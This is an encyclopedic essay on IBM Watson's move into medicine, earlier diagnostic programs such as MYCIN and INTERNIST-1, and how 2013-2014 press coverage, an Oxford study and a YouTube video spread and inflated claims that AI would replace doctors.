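# IBM Watson and the 2014 prediction that AI would replace doctors

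## IBM Watson and computer diagnosis before 2014

IBM Watson is a computer system that answers questions in ordinary English. An IBM research team led by David Ferrucci built it to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show in which contestants race to name what a clue describes. In February 2011 Watson beat two of the show's most successful champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, in a two-game match aired over three evenings, and won the $1 million first prize. Its software, DeepQA, generates many candidate answers to a question, gathers evidence for each and ranks them by confidence.

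Within three years IBM signed agreements with a large insurer and three of the best-known hospitals in the United States, and set up a business unit around the system. Around the same time, investors, economists, journalists and the maker of a popular video predicted that machines like Watson would soon do the work of doctors. IBM later sold many products under the Watson name, so a claim about "Watson" in medicine can refer to quite different software.

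### From the quiz to the clinic

IBM's website said *Jeopardy!* would be Watson's first test, but "the real test" would be applying the technology in other industries. Martin Ford, who writes about automation and employment, quoted that line the week of the match in *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?* (Ford, 2011). He thought customer support, legal research and medical diagnosis were obvious uses.

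Medicine was the first field IBM chose for Watson, and the company and its partners justified the choice mostly by how much doctors have to read. A doctor needs facts from textbooks and journals, which appear faster than anyone can read them, and from the electronic health record, the hospital's digital file on a patient. Much of that file is free text, which earlier medical programs mostly could not use. Martin Kohn, a doctor at IBM Research, told CMAJ, the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, in June 2013 that a patient could describe a headache, a sore eye and a fever in plain words, and Watson would then search the literature and the patient's record and make suggestions. A spokesperson for Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York gave another reason: a cancer doctor in an ordinary community may see a handful of patients a year where the center sees thousands. A trained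 Watson would give that doctor access to the center's experience.

The agreements followed in this order:

- September 2011: WellPoint, one of the largest American health insurers, agreed to develop the first commercial uses of Watson. An early job was to speed up the approval of medical tests.
- March 2012: Memorial Sloan Kettering agreed to train Watson in cancer care. Its doctors started with lung cancer. The product that came out of this work was Watson for Oncology, which ranks treatments for cancer patients.
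- October 2012: Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group in Ohio, arranged for medical students to work through cases with Watson.
- October 2013: MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced its own Watson project, the Oncology Expert Advisor, as part of a "mission to eradicate cancer". Fierce Biotech, a trade news site, recalled the phrase in 2017, after the center had suspended the project.
- January 2014: IBM created the Watson Group, a business unit with an announced budget of more than $1 billion, $100 million of it for investment in other companies. Its remit went well beyond medicine.

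These announcements described plans. In mid-2013 the Sloan Kettering doctors were still training Watson on hypothetical lung cancer cases. They expected to finish by the end of the year and then try the system on actual patient files.

### Diagnosis, treatment and the doctor's job

The hospitals were buying a form of clinical decision support, an established category of software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Examples range from simple warnings that two drugs interact badly to more ambitious tools that rank chemotherapy options. Craig Thompson, then president of Sloan Kettering, expected doctors to consult Watson much as they call a senior colleague about a hard case. The WellPoint work fits the category less well, because an insurer that approves a test is deciding what to pay for.

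Diagnosis, which identifies what is wrong with a patient, is easily confused with treatment selection, which decides what to do about it and usually comes afterwards. The difference matters when checking a machine's work, because a biopsy or laboratory culture can often confirm a diagnosis, whereas good doctors may reasonably choose different treatments for the same patient.

Press accounts of Watson blurred the distinction between diagnosis and treatment. The CMAJ article, for example, first describes Sloan Kettering's doctors teaching Watson to optimize treatments for lung cancer, then some paragraphs later describes Watson as "focusing on hypothetical lung cancer diagnoses". Kohn's example of the headache and the fever also concerned diagnosis. The article briefly mentions that nobody was yet working on the version that patients would use for their own diagnoses. A reader could easily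 conclude that Watson was learning to detect cancer, when doctors were teaching it to choose treatments for patients whose cancer had already been diagnosed.

The word "work" can cause similar confusion because it can mean a task or an occupation. A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan. An occupation is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A cancer doctor examines people, orders tests, interprets the reports, chooses drugs, changes the dose when side effects appear, breaks bad news and takes responsibility for all of it. Ranking treatments is one of these tasks. Software can take over a task without eliminating the occupation, though the mix of tasks may change, so evidence that a machine performs a task well does not show how many doctors a hospital will employ.

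### The idea before Watson

IBM worked on computer diagnosis decades before Watson. Greene and Lea (2019), in *Digital Futures Past*, a history of computing in medicine, describe a late-1950s project in which IBM engineers and doctors at Cornell and Mount Sinai tried to mechanize the diagnosis of blood diseases. They began with punch cards and moved on to an IBM 704 computer, which sorted patients' symptoms and signs into clusters without help from a textbook. The clusters largely matched the diseases in textbooks. This was reassuring in 1959, but ten years later the Cornell team conceded that matching the textbook was the most they could expect from the method, even in a field of medicine that lends itself to logical trees.

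Other groups of the period had no firm standard for judging the computer, because experts often disagreed about the correct diagnosis. Computers did succeed at reading electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Greene and Lea observe that this practice became so ordinary that people stopped thinking of it as computer diagnosis.

In 1960, people were already arguing about whether computers would replace doctors. That year the inventor Vladimir Zworykin complained of "the misconception that we were trying to replace the doctor". He saw electronic memory as an extension of the doctor's own.

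William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, went further ten years later in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Medicine and the Computer*, Schwartz (1970) expected computers to change medicine chiefly by adding to the doctor's intellectual work and, "in some cases, largely replacing" it. He said the health system might be "basically different" by the year 2000, but did not firmly predict it. In most of the passages that appear in the lecture slides of Szolovits (2019), *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, the computer is a consultant that follows the patient's history and laboratory results, alerts the doctor to likely diagnoses and suggests a safe course of action, while the doctor concentrates on bedside skills and judgment. But Schwartz also imagined that health workers with less training than doctors might take over a large part of primary care with a computer's support,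 and thought that machines might largely or fully automate anesthesia. He based his argument on a shortage of doctors and a widening gap between what a doctor should know and what one can remember. IBM's partners made much the same argument for Watson four decades later.

Some of Schwartz's contemporaries made predictions without his qualifications. In 1976 the psychiatrist Jerrold Maxmen forecast a "post-physician era" in the twenty-first century, in which paramedics and computers would provide the care. *On the Prospects for a (Deep) Learning Health Care System* (2018) cites his forecast and says that the mass extinction of physicians remains unlikely.

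### MYCIN

One of the two best-known medical programs of the 1970s covered a narrow field in depth, and the other tried to cover nearly all of adult medicine. The narrow one was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan, Stanley Cohen and others built at Stanford University to advise on serious infections. Doctors needed help with prescribing antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter from the builders' book on the project, reports that in one community hospital an expert panel judged only 13% of decisions to give antibiotics rational and 66% clearly irrational.

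MYCIN stored its knowledge as if-then rules. One was roughly this: if the organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that it is streptococcus. The program worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that could conclude its identity, then for rules that could establish the conditions of the first ones. When no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor for it. It then recommended drugs for the likely organisms, taking into account factors such as allergies and kidney function. On request, it could display the rules behind its advice.

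MYCIN also did remarkably well for its time in a careful test. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. MYCIN's were acceptable in 65% of ratings, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty specialists and 30% for the student. Ten cases is a small number, and the best of the faculty specialists came within two ratings out of 80 of MYCIN's score, so the result is better evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists than that it was superior.

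Yet no hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. Its builders explained why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the same book, and hardly any of their reasons concern the quality of the advice. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for a consultant. Those who did want one had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long list of questions, many of which asked for laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or an hour. The inconvenience came partly from an early design choice. The team had first considered a program that would monitor prescriptions automatically, but chose an interactive consultant, which would have taken more of doctors' time, partly to avoid having to link three hospital computers.

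Two of the program's infectious disease experts were also leaving Stanford, funds for extending the rules were hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to more interesting problems. Active work stopped in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made the program's knowledge badly out of date.

The team applied these lessons to cancer in ONCOCIN, a successor that advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. It went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981, three decades before Sloan Kettering began to train Watson. ONCOCIN replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, and using it took five to seven minutes at the terminal. Doctors could change its recommendations.

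### INTERNIST-1

At the University of Pittsburgh, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers built INTERNIST-1, a program meant to cover all of internal medicine, though only for diagnosis. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that it held profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, which took 15 person-years to compile.

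Each finding in a profile had two numbers, one for how strongly it suggested the disease and one for how often patients with the disease had it. A third number, the same for every disease, rated how important it was to explain the finding. The program used these numbers to score each disease. Fever added only 1 point to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, because so many illnesses cause it, but the absence of fever subtracted 15, because most patients with the disease have one. A characteristic abnormality in a liver biopsy added 20. The program also subtracted points for findings that the disease could not explain. After ranking the diseases, it had to work out which were rivals and which might be present together. It treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone.

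Miller and colleagues tried the program on 19 hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic exercises. It performed about as well as the hospital doctors who had treated the patients, but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. The team concluded the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. It sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause, and it could not explain its reasoning to a doctor.

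Schwartz returned to the subject with two computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) traced the trouble to the programs' designs. Rules interfered with one another in unexpected ways as their number grew, and a field as broad as internal medicine was probably too complex to write down as rules at all. Programs that matched patients to stored profiles coped poorly with unusual forms of a disease, illnesses that change over time, and diseases that alter the signs of another. Schwartz and his colleagues wrote that few if any programs had an active role as consultants to physicians.

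They also looked back at the 1970 forecast, then just past its halfway point, and described it as a prediction that computers would become a powerful extension of the physician's intellect, leaving out the part about "largely replacing". They were unsure of even this weaker version, and thought programs that could greatly assist the doctor were still possible by 2000 but highly unlikely much sooner. Nineteen years after that deadline, one of the three, Szolovits (2019), wrote in *AI for the M.D.* that Schwartz's dream of smart medical technologies "for the most part, remains just that".

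## How the prediction spread in 2013 and 2014

In February 2013 IBM, WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering announced the first commercial products based on Watson. One was to advise on lung cancer treatment, and the others were to help an insurer decide which care to approve. Over the next eighteen months journalists, two Oxford researchers and a YouTube video maker described Watson as a working doctor or something close to one. Most of their claims about its abilities originated with IBM and its partners, though some writers took them from one another. Several made Watson sound more capable or more widely used than their sources had.

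### Jonathan Cohn's essay

The journalist Jonathan Cohn wrote about Watson in *The Robot Will See You Now*, an essay in the March 2013 issue of *The Atlantic* that the website Portside reprinted at length. It opens with a case that researchers at Sloan Kettering made up to train Watson and to show what it could do, though Cohn reveals this only after describing the case. The patient, Harley Lukov, is a 62-year-old from New Jersey whose lung cancer has spread to his liver. His doctor tests the tumor for the two mutations that lung cancer specialists usually look for, finds neither, and prepares to start standard chemotherapy. But the tumor has a third mutation, and a doctor who knew the latest research might have tested for it and found Lukov a clinical trial.

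Cohn cautioned that Watson still had to learn to understand and analyze medical information before it could make real recommendations, and that nobody yet knew whether it would improve care. He added that it might be a hindrance if it told doctors only what they already knew or led them to order needless tests.

Cohn also brought the replacement prediction to general readers. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had written in 2012 that a world mostly without doctors was "more likely than not", and Cohn reported his estimate that machines would someday replace four out of five American physicians. Cohn contrasted this with a tweet by Bijan Salehizadeh, a doctor and venture capitalist, about "the anti-doctor rantings of the silicon valley tech crowd". Cohn sided with the experts who expected a tool that helps doctors, at least for the foreseeable future. He was blunter in an interview for Marketplace's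 *Forget WebMD. Hello, Robot, M.D* (2013), where he said, "I'm not saying that robots will replace your doctor", although readers who saw only the title of his essay could easily have thought he was.

### The lung cancer claim

The claim that Watson diagnosed lung cancer better than doctors goes back to Samuel Nussbaum, WellPoint's chief medical officer, who seems to have been talking about treatment, not diagnosis. Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson's open for healthcare business, claiming 90% accuracy*, a short item based on a *Forbes* article, reports his claim that health care providers make accurate treatment decisions in 50% of lung cancer cases and that Watson can make them in 90%. SiliconANGLE's *Paging Dr. Watson! IBM Puts Its AI to Work in Healthcare* (2013) gives the same two numbers but applies them to hospital care in general, with professionals reaching 90% with Watson's help.

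Neither report includes the data behind its numbers. The partners' joint announcement of February 8, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, has no figure for how often Watson was right. To judge Nussbaum's claim, a reader would need to know how many cases Watson was given, whether the doctors were given the same ones, and who decided which treatment was correct. The last point is especially important because good doctors can reasonably disagree about treatment.

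The 50% figure for human doctors may have come from studies of ordinary medical care rather than a comparison with Watson. In June 2013 Nussbaum told an IBM conference that, according to studies, patients get the right treatment only 55% of the time, and he compared seeing a doctor to flipping a coin. He may have had in mind a well-known 2003 study led by Elizabeth McGlynn of the RAND Corporation, which found that American adults received about 55% of the care that guidelines recommended for a wide range of conditions. If so, the 50% for doctors and the 90% for Watson measured different things in different patients.

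Journalists began to write about diagnosis almost at once. In the Associated Press article *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially*, Fitzgerald (2013) described a product "to help diagnose and treat lung cancer", but later explained that the computer would consider which treatment was most likely to succeed. Insurance Journal (2013) ran nearly identical text three days later, with "help assess treatments" in place of the words about diagnosis. *Wired UK*, however, that same day presented Nussbaum's numbers as rates of successful diagnosis, under a headline that called Watson better than human doctors at diagnosing cancer.

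The new version should have looked odd, because doctors usually confirm lung cancer with a biopsy and it would be very surprising if they were right only half the time. Yet this version lasted. ABA Journal's *Are you smarter than a robot?*, a summary for lawyers of another *Forbes* article, states as fact that Watson "has bested humans in diagnosing lung cancer". By then the claim no longer included the numbers or the name of the executive who made it, so readers were less likely to notice that he worked for the company selling the product.

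### Counting what Watson had read

A second set of numbers made Watson's medical training sound immense. In April 2014, Business Insider's *IBM's Watson Supercomputer May Soon Be The Best Doctor In The World* quoted a sentence from *Forbes* that listed four of them. All four closely match figures in the February 2013 announcement, where they describe two different kinds of product.

| In the February 2013 announcement | Product | In *Forbes*, as Business Insider quoted it |
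|---|---|---|
| More than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence | Cancer treatment | 605,000 pieces of medical evidence |
| 2 million pages from journals and clinical trials | Cancer treatment | 2 million pages of text |
| More than 25,000 test case scenarios | Insurance approval | 25,000 training cases |
| More than 14,700 hours of training by nurses | Insurance approval | 14,700 clinician hours |

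The 25,000 cases and the 14,700 hours had therefore gone into software that compared doctors' requests with WellPoint's policies. According to the announcement, the cancer work started with 1,500 lung cancer cases. Combined in one sentence, the numbers suggest that clinicians had put years of labor and tens of thousands of cases into teaching a single machine to practice medicine. They also measure only what went into Watson, including the two million pages of text, and not how often its advice was correct.

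The rest of Business Insider's article is more mixed than its headline. It opens with Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was convinced that Watson would soon be the world's best diagnostician if it was not already. It repeats WellPoint's claim in its diagnostic form, that Watson was already significantly better than doctors at diagnosing lung cancer. But it says that Watson "still has a ways to go" before it catches up with the best human diagnosticians, and that only a handful of customers were using it in their daily business. The article does not reconcile these statements. Readers are more likely to remember the enthusiastic passages, although the headline's "may soon" fits the cautious ones.

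### The Oxford study

The claim had meanwhile entered academic work. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a University of Oxford paper dated September 17, estimated how easily computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne wrote that "diagnostics tasks are already being computerised" in health care, and gave the example of cancer doctors at Sloan Kettering "using IBM's Watson computer to provide chronic care and cancer treatment diagnostics". They said Watson compared each patient with 2 million journal pages, 600,000 reports of medical evidence, and 1.5 million patient records and trials to "diagnose and develop a treatment plan".

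Frey and Osborne cited Cohn for all this, who had written that Watson was not ready to make recommendations for real patients. Their numbers match the February announcement, but they again presented a plan as fact. According to the announcement, Watson had "the power to sift through" 1.5 million patient records, whereas Frey and Osborne wrote that the knowledge in such records was in use.

They could have cited Nussbaum for the claim that doctors were already using the system. SiliconANGLE's *The Watson Healthcare Revolution Begins* (2013) reported him as saying at the June conference that doctors at Sloan Kettering had started using Watson "as a diagnostic tool" with lung and breast cancer patients. SiliconANGLE's *Watson in Healthcare Goes Live at Memorial Sloan-Kettering, WellPoint* (2013), published the following week, reported that Watson had gone live within the previous three months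 and had worked on only "a few cases". Nussbaum said that in at least one case it had led to a change from the treatment that a leading specialist had first recommended.

That same month the hospital's own president, Craig Thompson, said Watson was still training on hypothetical cases and would move on to actual patient files later. He was optimistic about its progress, saying it had advanced from the level of a third-year medical student to that of the center's fellows, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. His account is more credible than Nussbaum's because his staff were doing the training, while Nussbaum's company was selling the result. Even if Nussbaum was right, a few cases are far less than the routine practice that Frey and Osborne described.

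Their mistake barely affects their best-known result, that about 47% of American employment was at risk, because they used Watson only as an illustration and calculated the estimate separately. But it did make the evidence about Watson look stronger. By 2014 journalists were citing the Oxford study beside stories about Watson, as the ABA Journal did. A reader who saw the lung cancer claim in a business article and the account of Sloan Kettering's doctors in an Oxford paper would naturally take them as independent confirmation of Watson's progress, although both came from IBM, WellPoint and Sloan Kettering.

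### Doubts already in print

A less flattering account of Watson appeared in January 2014, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Watson had brought in less than $100 million in total by October 2013, although IBM hoped for more than $1 billion a year by 2018. FierceHealthcare's *IBM's Watson slow to convert knowledge into dollars and cents* summarized the newspaper's findings on the medical projects. An IBM executive had described the project at MD Anderson, the largest Watson deal at close to $15 million, as "in a ditch" in early 2013. The hospital's doctors and IBM's engineers had not understood each other's needs and at first met only occasionally. Lynda Chin of MD Anderson said the work was back on track. At WellPoint, Watson had at first struggled to learn the insurer's policies, but a vice president said it had since become part of how the company did business.

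MIT Technology Review's *Facing Doubters, IBM Expands Plans for Watson* (January 9, 2014) also reported on how well Watson worked. In 2013, researchers at Sloan Kettering, the hospital that knew the system best, had presented results to the American Society of Clinical Oncology, the main professional body for American cancer doctors. Watson had correctly identified all the key facts in a patient's records less than half the time, though the ability to extract those facts was supposed to set it apart from earlier medical programs. Doctors said Watson could consistently recommend the correct treatments when people entered the facts in an orderly form.

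The Maine Center for Cancer Medicine, one of the first two customers, had agreed to try the lung cancer product. In February 2013 an IBM manager told the Associated Press that it should be running there by March. Almost a year later Steven D'Amato, the center's executive director, told MIT Technology Review that Watson was "still a medical student" and "not ready for prime time". He thought it might take years to perfect.

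Peter Szolovits, who had helped to review the medical programs of the 1970s and 1980s, complained in the same article that almost everything known about Watson's medical work came from "the marketing and publicity departments". Rob High, the chief technology officer of IBM's new Watson unit, answered that the company had not moved too early, because such a system improves only when people use it on real examples. That is a fair argument for selling an unfinished product to hospitals that know it is unfinished, but it also amounts to an admission that Watson was unfinished. Three months later, Business Insider suggested that Watson might soon be the best doctor in the world.

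### The *Guardian* and "Humans Need Not Apply"

In June 2014 the *Guardian* published an article by Tom Meltzer on the automation of the professions. Meltzer began by saying that software had been replacing bookkeepers, secretaries and travel agents, and that Frey and Osborne had predicted computers could make nearly half of jobs redundant within 10 to 20 years. Lawyers, architects and accountants had thought their long training would protect them, he wrote, and "now even doctors" were under threat. Afflictor's *Now Even Doctors Face The Looming Threat Of Possible Obsolescence* takes its title from this opening. The Associated Press investigation that Meltzer cited for the lost jobs covered fairly well-paid middle-class work in general, so it was evidence about office staff, not doctors.

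The *Guardian* relied on other examples for medicine. MedicalBrief's *Job losses in medicine*, a digest for health professionals, lists them: pattern-recognition software "routinely" outperformed expert radiologists, and simple computer questionnaires outperformed diagnosticians. Each claim is about a single task. The digest also says Khosla predicted that machines would replace 80% of doctors "within a generation", where Cohn had written "someday".

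The prediction reached its largest audience through "Humans Need Not Apply", a 15-minute video that CGP Grey, a pseudonymous maker of explanatory films, posted on YouTube on August 13, 2014. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) reported in a *Fortune* column, *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next*, that the video had 1.5 million views by the morning of August 17. By June 2026 it had over 18 million.

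Grey's main argument compares people with horses. For centuries new technology had changed horses' work without making them unnecessary, and a horse around 1900 might have concluded that this would continue. Then cars and other engines replaced horses' muscles, and the world's horse population declined after peaking in 1915. Grey says computers are now replacing human minds as engines replaced muscles, and he sees no economic law that guarantees people new work when machines can do all of it better and more cheaply. He says technology improves "at a rate biology can't match". He concludes that machines could replace at least 45% of jobs, and compares this with the 25% unemployment of the Great Depression.

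Grey's comparison with horses is a good answer to anyone who thinks new jobs must appear because they always have, but it is weaker as a forecast for a particular profession. Employers kept horses mainly to pull and carry, so machines that did this better removed the reason to keep them. Doctors do many tasks besides diagnosis, and a machine that diagnoses well leaves those undone. The comparison would apply to doctors only if machines could do most of their job.

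Grey cites Watson as evidence that robot doctors are coming. He presents *Jeopardy!* as a side project and says that Watson's real work is to be the best doctor in the world. Business Insider had used the same phrase in a headline four months earlier, though Grey may have found it elsewhere. He says Watson is already giving guidance on lung cancer treatment at Sloan Kettering. He argues that machines don't have to be perfect, only make fewer mistakes than human doctors, whose misdiagnoses he calls terrifying. He concludes that not all doctors will go away but that there will be less need for general ones, a milder claim than the video's title.

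Press coverage was less restrained. Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry* said that professional robots could "easily" take over diagnosis and treatment from doctors. Elmer-DeWitt, who found the video "disturbingly persuasive", summed up its message as saying that nearly every job would inevitably be automated, about twice the share Grey had claimed. Business Insider covered the video the day it appeared, under a headline saying that not even doctors and lawyers were safe.

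### Whether people panicked

The *Forbes* article that the ABA Journal summarized described a "drumbeat of worry", and some doctors shared it. One wrote in Quartz that medicine was the part of life where they felt "most replaceable". But there is little sign of panic outside the press.

On August 6, 2014, a week before Grey's video, the Pew Research Center published *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, for which it had asked 1,896 technologists, researchers and other specialists how automation would affect employment by 2025. About 48% expected robots and software to displace significant numbers of both blue-collar and white-collar workers. The other 52% expected technology to create at least as many jobs as it destroyed. The participants chose to answer and were not a random sample, so the narrow majority means little. The survey does show that mass displacement was a respectable opinion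 in 2014, though many informed people rejected it. The question was about work in general, not medicine specifically.

Americans were more hopeful about technology than the headlines suggested. In a Pew poll of about 1,000 adults, published in April 2014, 59% thought technological change would make life in the future mostly better, and 30% thought it would make life mostly worse. But 65% said it would be a change for the worse if robots became the main caregivers for the elderly and people in poor health. That objection is about the quality of care rather than a fear that doctors would soon be out of work.

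Would-be doctors had the most to lose if the prediction was right, since an American who started medical school in 2014 could not expect to practice independently before about 2021. The Association of American Medical Colleges counted 48,014 applicants for entry in 2013, a record at the time, and 49,480 for 2014. Applicants for 2015 began submitting their forms in June 2014, the month of the *Guardian* article, and many were still applying when Grey's video came out. There were 52,550 of them, about 6% more than the year before. Applicants were not yet turning away from the profession, although a slower loss of confidence might not show in these figures because students prepare for medical school for years.

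## The case that machines would replace most doctors

The prediction's best-known advocate was Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. His firm invested in start-ups that made phone attachments and software for diagnosis, so he stood to gain if he was right. But he gave reasons that others could check, and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the British father and son Richard and Daniel Susskind reached similar conclusions in different ways.

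### Khosla's essay

Khosla made his case in *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms*, an essay published on the technology site TechCrunch in January 2012. In a 2017 interview, Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)*, he recalled that before writing the essay he had torn a knee ligament while skiing, shown the scan to three very experienced doctors and received three different recommendations. He had also concluded that no budget could produce enough medical schools and professors to train the doctors India needed within ten years, so for many of the patients he had in mind, the alternative to a machine was no doctor.

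The essay starts with an ordinary appointment. The patient waits, a nurse checks pulse and blood pressure, and the doctor spends at most 15 minutes asking about symptoms, looking down the patient's throat and writing a prescription. Khosla says this usually ends in a routine diagnosis and a standard treatment, which a program could provide at least as well as the median doctor. Phones would soon take the measurements, and the patient already supplies the symptoms. He asks why every diagnostician needs ten or more years of training if doctors can get the diagnosis right 90% of the time from so little information.

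American figures give this some support. According to INFORMS's *Algorithm is the new doctor and data is the new drug* (2014), in a 2010 survey of visits to doctors' offices, the most common reason for going was a cough, and the most common diagnosis was ordinary high blood pressure, which algorithms could already detect. But common complaints are not always simple, since a cough may come from a cold or from lung cancer, and patients go to the doctor partly to find out which.

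Khosla also argues that no doctor can remember every patient's old test results, everything learned in medical school twenty years earlier and the whole of the standard reference book on drugs. His own doctor, whom he considered very good, had not checked whether his genes made him less responsive to metformin, a diabetes drug. He guesses that doctors' biases usually settle questions that patients should decide for themselves, such as whether a longer life is worth a harsh treatment, often without the doctor or the patient noticing.

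Khosla next argues that wristbands, phones and cheap genetic sequencing would record what is normal for each patient, which a doctor who sees people only when they are ill rarely knows. Software could compare these records with those of millions of other patients, far more than any person could read. Khosla does not discuss MYCIN or INTERNIST-1, but if he was right about this, doctors would no longer have to type in the facts, nor experts write down all the knowledge by hand, which were two of the obstacles that had held those systems back.

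He concludes that people will eventually not need the average doctor for 90 to 99% of their medical care. The best 10 or 20% of doctors would remain for at least two decades to help the software improve. He is less clear about the rest, saying both that the world will be mostly without average doctors and that doctors who are not brilliant diagnosticians will have more time for empathy and advice.

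He suggests, with question marks, that software might give useful second opinions in three to seven years and greatly extend doctors' understanding in five to ten. Within 10 to 15 years, or roughly 2022 to 2027, he expects a phone to give him an opinion "far more accurate" than the average physician's, if investment continues and the American Medical Association does not block the technology politically.

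Khosla cites Watson as evidence that this is feasible. He says that, with enough data, diagnosis "or 90% of it is an easier task than Jeopardy". He offers little support beyond the fact that experts had once thought the quiz too hard for a computer. Business Insider later supported the claim by arguing that medicine is a narrower subject than general knowledge. That is true, but a narrower subject can still be harder if the questions are less clear.

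### The 80 percent

The number people most associate with Khosla is his forecast that technology would replace 80% of doctors. It comes from a talk he gave later that year, not from the essay. HIT Consultant (2012) dates the talk to August 28, when Thomas Goetz of *Wired* interviewed him on stage at a San Francisco conference held by Rock Health, a backer of health start-ups. Davis Liu, a family doctor in the audience, described it in *Vinod Khosla*, a blog post whose full title says technology will replace "80 Percent of Docs". By Liu's account, Khosla compared health care to witchcraft, said that a driverless car was a hundred times more complex a problem than diagnosis, and challenged any doctor in the room to answer him, but nobody did. Liu wondered where the 80% had come from.

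Khosla's own report suggests that the 80% figure is a target for the machine. He said its expertise would have to reach the 80th percentile of doctors, which means being better than 80% of them. The figure becomes a forecast of job losses only if hospitals stop employing every doctor who diagnoses less well than the machine, which would make sense only if diagnosis were most of a doctor's job.

In December 2012, Khosla applied the same number to doctors' work in a *Fortune* essay, *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*. He predicted that computers would diagnose and plan treatment, while staff chosen for their kindness would look after the patients. KQED's *Will Computers Ever Be Able to Make Diagnoses as Well as Physicians*, by the physician Robert Wachter, quotes a narrower prediction that automated care would displace up to 80% of doctors' "diagnostic and prescription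 work" by 2025. In October 2016, when a rival investor, Marc Andreessen, said Khosla believed that doctors would go away, Khosla objected angrily. Fortune's *How Virtual Doctor Visits Could Rehumanize Health Care* (2016) reports that he republished a long paper suggesting that technology would let doctors spend 80% of their time on the human side of medicine.

He had some grounds for complaint, since both of his 2012 essays keep a place for some doctors. But the first also recalls his offhand remark that the best solution was to get rid of doctors, and says this gut reaction was probably right. On stage that August, according to HIT Consultant, he said that people would eventually not need doctors. The December 2012 essay says "we'll need fewer doctors", and he told Xconomy in 2017 that there was no reason for a cancer doctor to be human. MIT Technology Review's *More Phones, Fewer Doctors*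 (2014) summarized his view as a prediction that most doctors would be out of a job, which was closer to what he had written than his own later account was.

### McAfee's five reasons

McAfee's case was specifically about Watson. In a 2011 blog post, which Business Insider quoted at length three years later, he gave five reasons why a medical version would change everything:

1. It would know everything that medicine knows, and never forget or overlook any of it.
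2. It would be accurate, if it was as good at medical questions as Watson was at quiz questions.
3. It would be consistent, always giving the same diagnosis for the same facts, and never tired, hungover or in the middle of a divorce.
4. Each additional diagnosis would cost almost nothing, unless the machine ordered tests.
5. Anyone with a computer or a phone could use it, anywhere in the world.

The second reason explicitly assumes that medical questions resemble quiz questions. Even if they did, Watson's score on *Jeopardy!* would not show that it could replace doctors. By Wachter's count, it was right on 66 of the 75 clues on which it buzzed in, or 88%, and it could stay silent when unsure. The first reason makes part of the same assumption. A computer can store the medical literature, but to overlook nothing it must also find the relevant passage from a patient's vague and incomplete account,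 as Watson did from a carefully written clue.

Consistency, low cost and reach are advantages of software in general and do not depend on Watson's performance in the quiz. MYCIN would have had them too if it had run on today's phones. But they are only worth having if the machine is accurate. A flaw in a widely used program would affect far more people than one doctor's mistake, because the program would repeat it with every similar patient.

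The argument about reach is probably the best of the five, because it does not require the machine to beat a good doctor. The journalist Ezra Klein, whom Goodman quotes in *A Visit to Dr. Watson*, conceded in 2011 that there would be no human touch "unless you want to pay extra for one", but said there would also be no waiting times. Someone who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment, or never get one, might reasonably accept that trade.

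Wachter raised the usual objection with both McAfee and Khosla, which is that experienced doctors can see two patients with the same temperature, heart rate and blood counts and tell which one is seriously ill. He called this the eyeball test. Khosla asked in reply whether the doctor's clues were impossible to measure or just weren't being measured, and said that a rigorous study would show the test to be much less reliable than doctors think. McAfee answered similarly in The Health Care Blog's *Healthcare and the Second Machine Age*. Nobody admits to having below-average intuition, he said, and much of what looks uniquely human is "a data problem". A camera could record the patient's skin tone and body language, a microphone could record the voice, and software could learn which patterns go with which diseases.

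This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intuition is beyond machines in principle, but in August 2014 it described equipment and data that clinics did not yet have. McAfee thought the benefits would arrive within a decade. He also said that severing the human link would be "a deeply bad idea", so he was arguing for a machine to replace the doctor as diagnostician, with people still involved in care.

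### The Susskinds on tasks and outcomes

Richard Susskind, an adviser on legal technology, and Daniel Susskind, an economist, made a more general argument in their 2015 book *The Future of the Professions*. Their main claim was that in the long run "we will neither need nor want" professionals to work as they did in the twentieth century (quoted in Bates, 2016, *Book review the future of the professions including teaching*).

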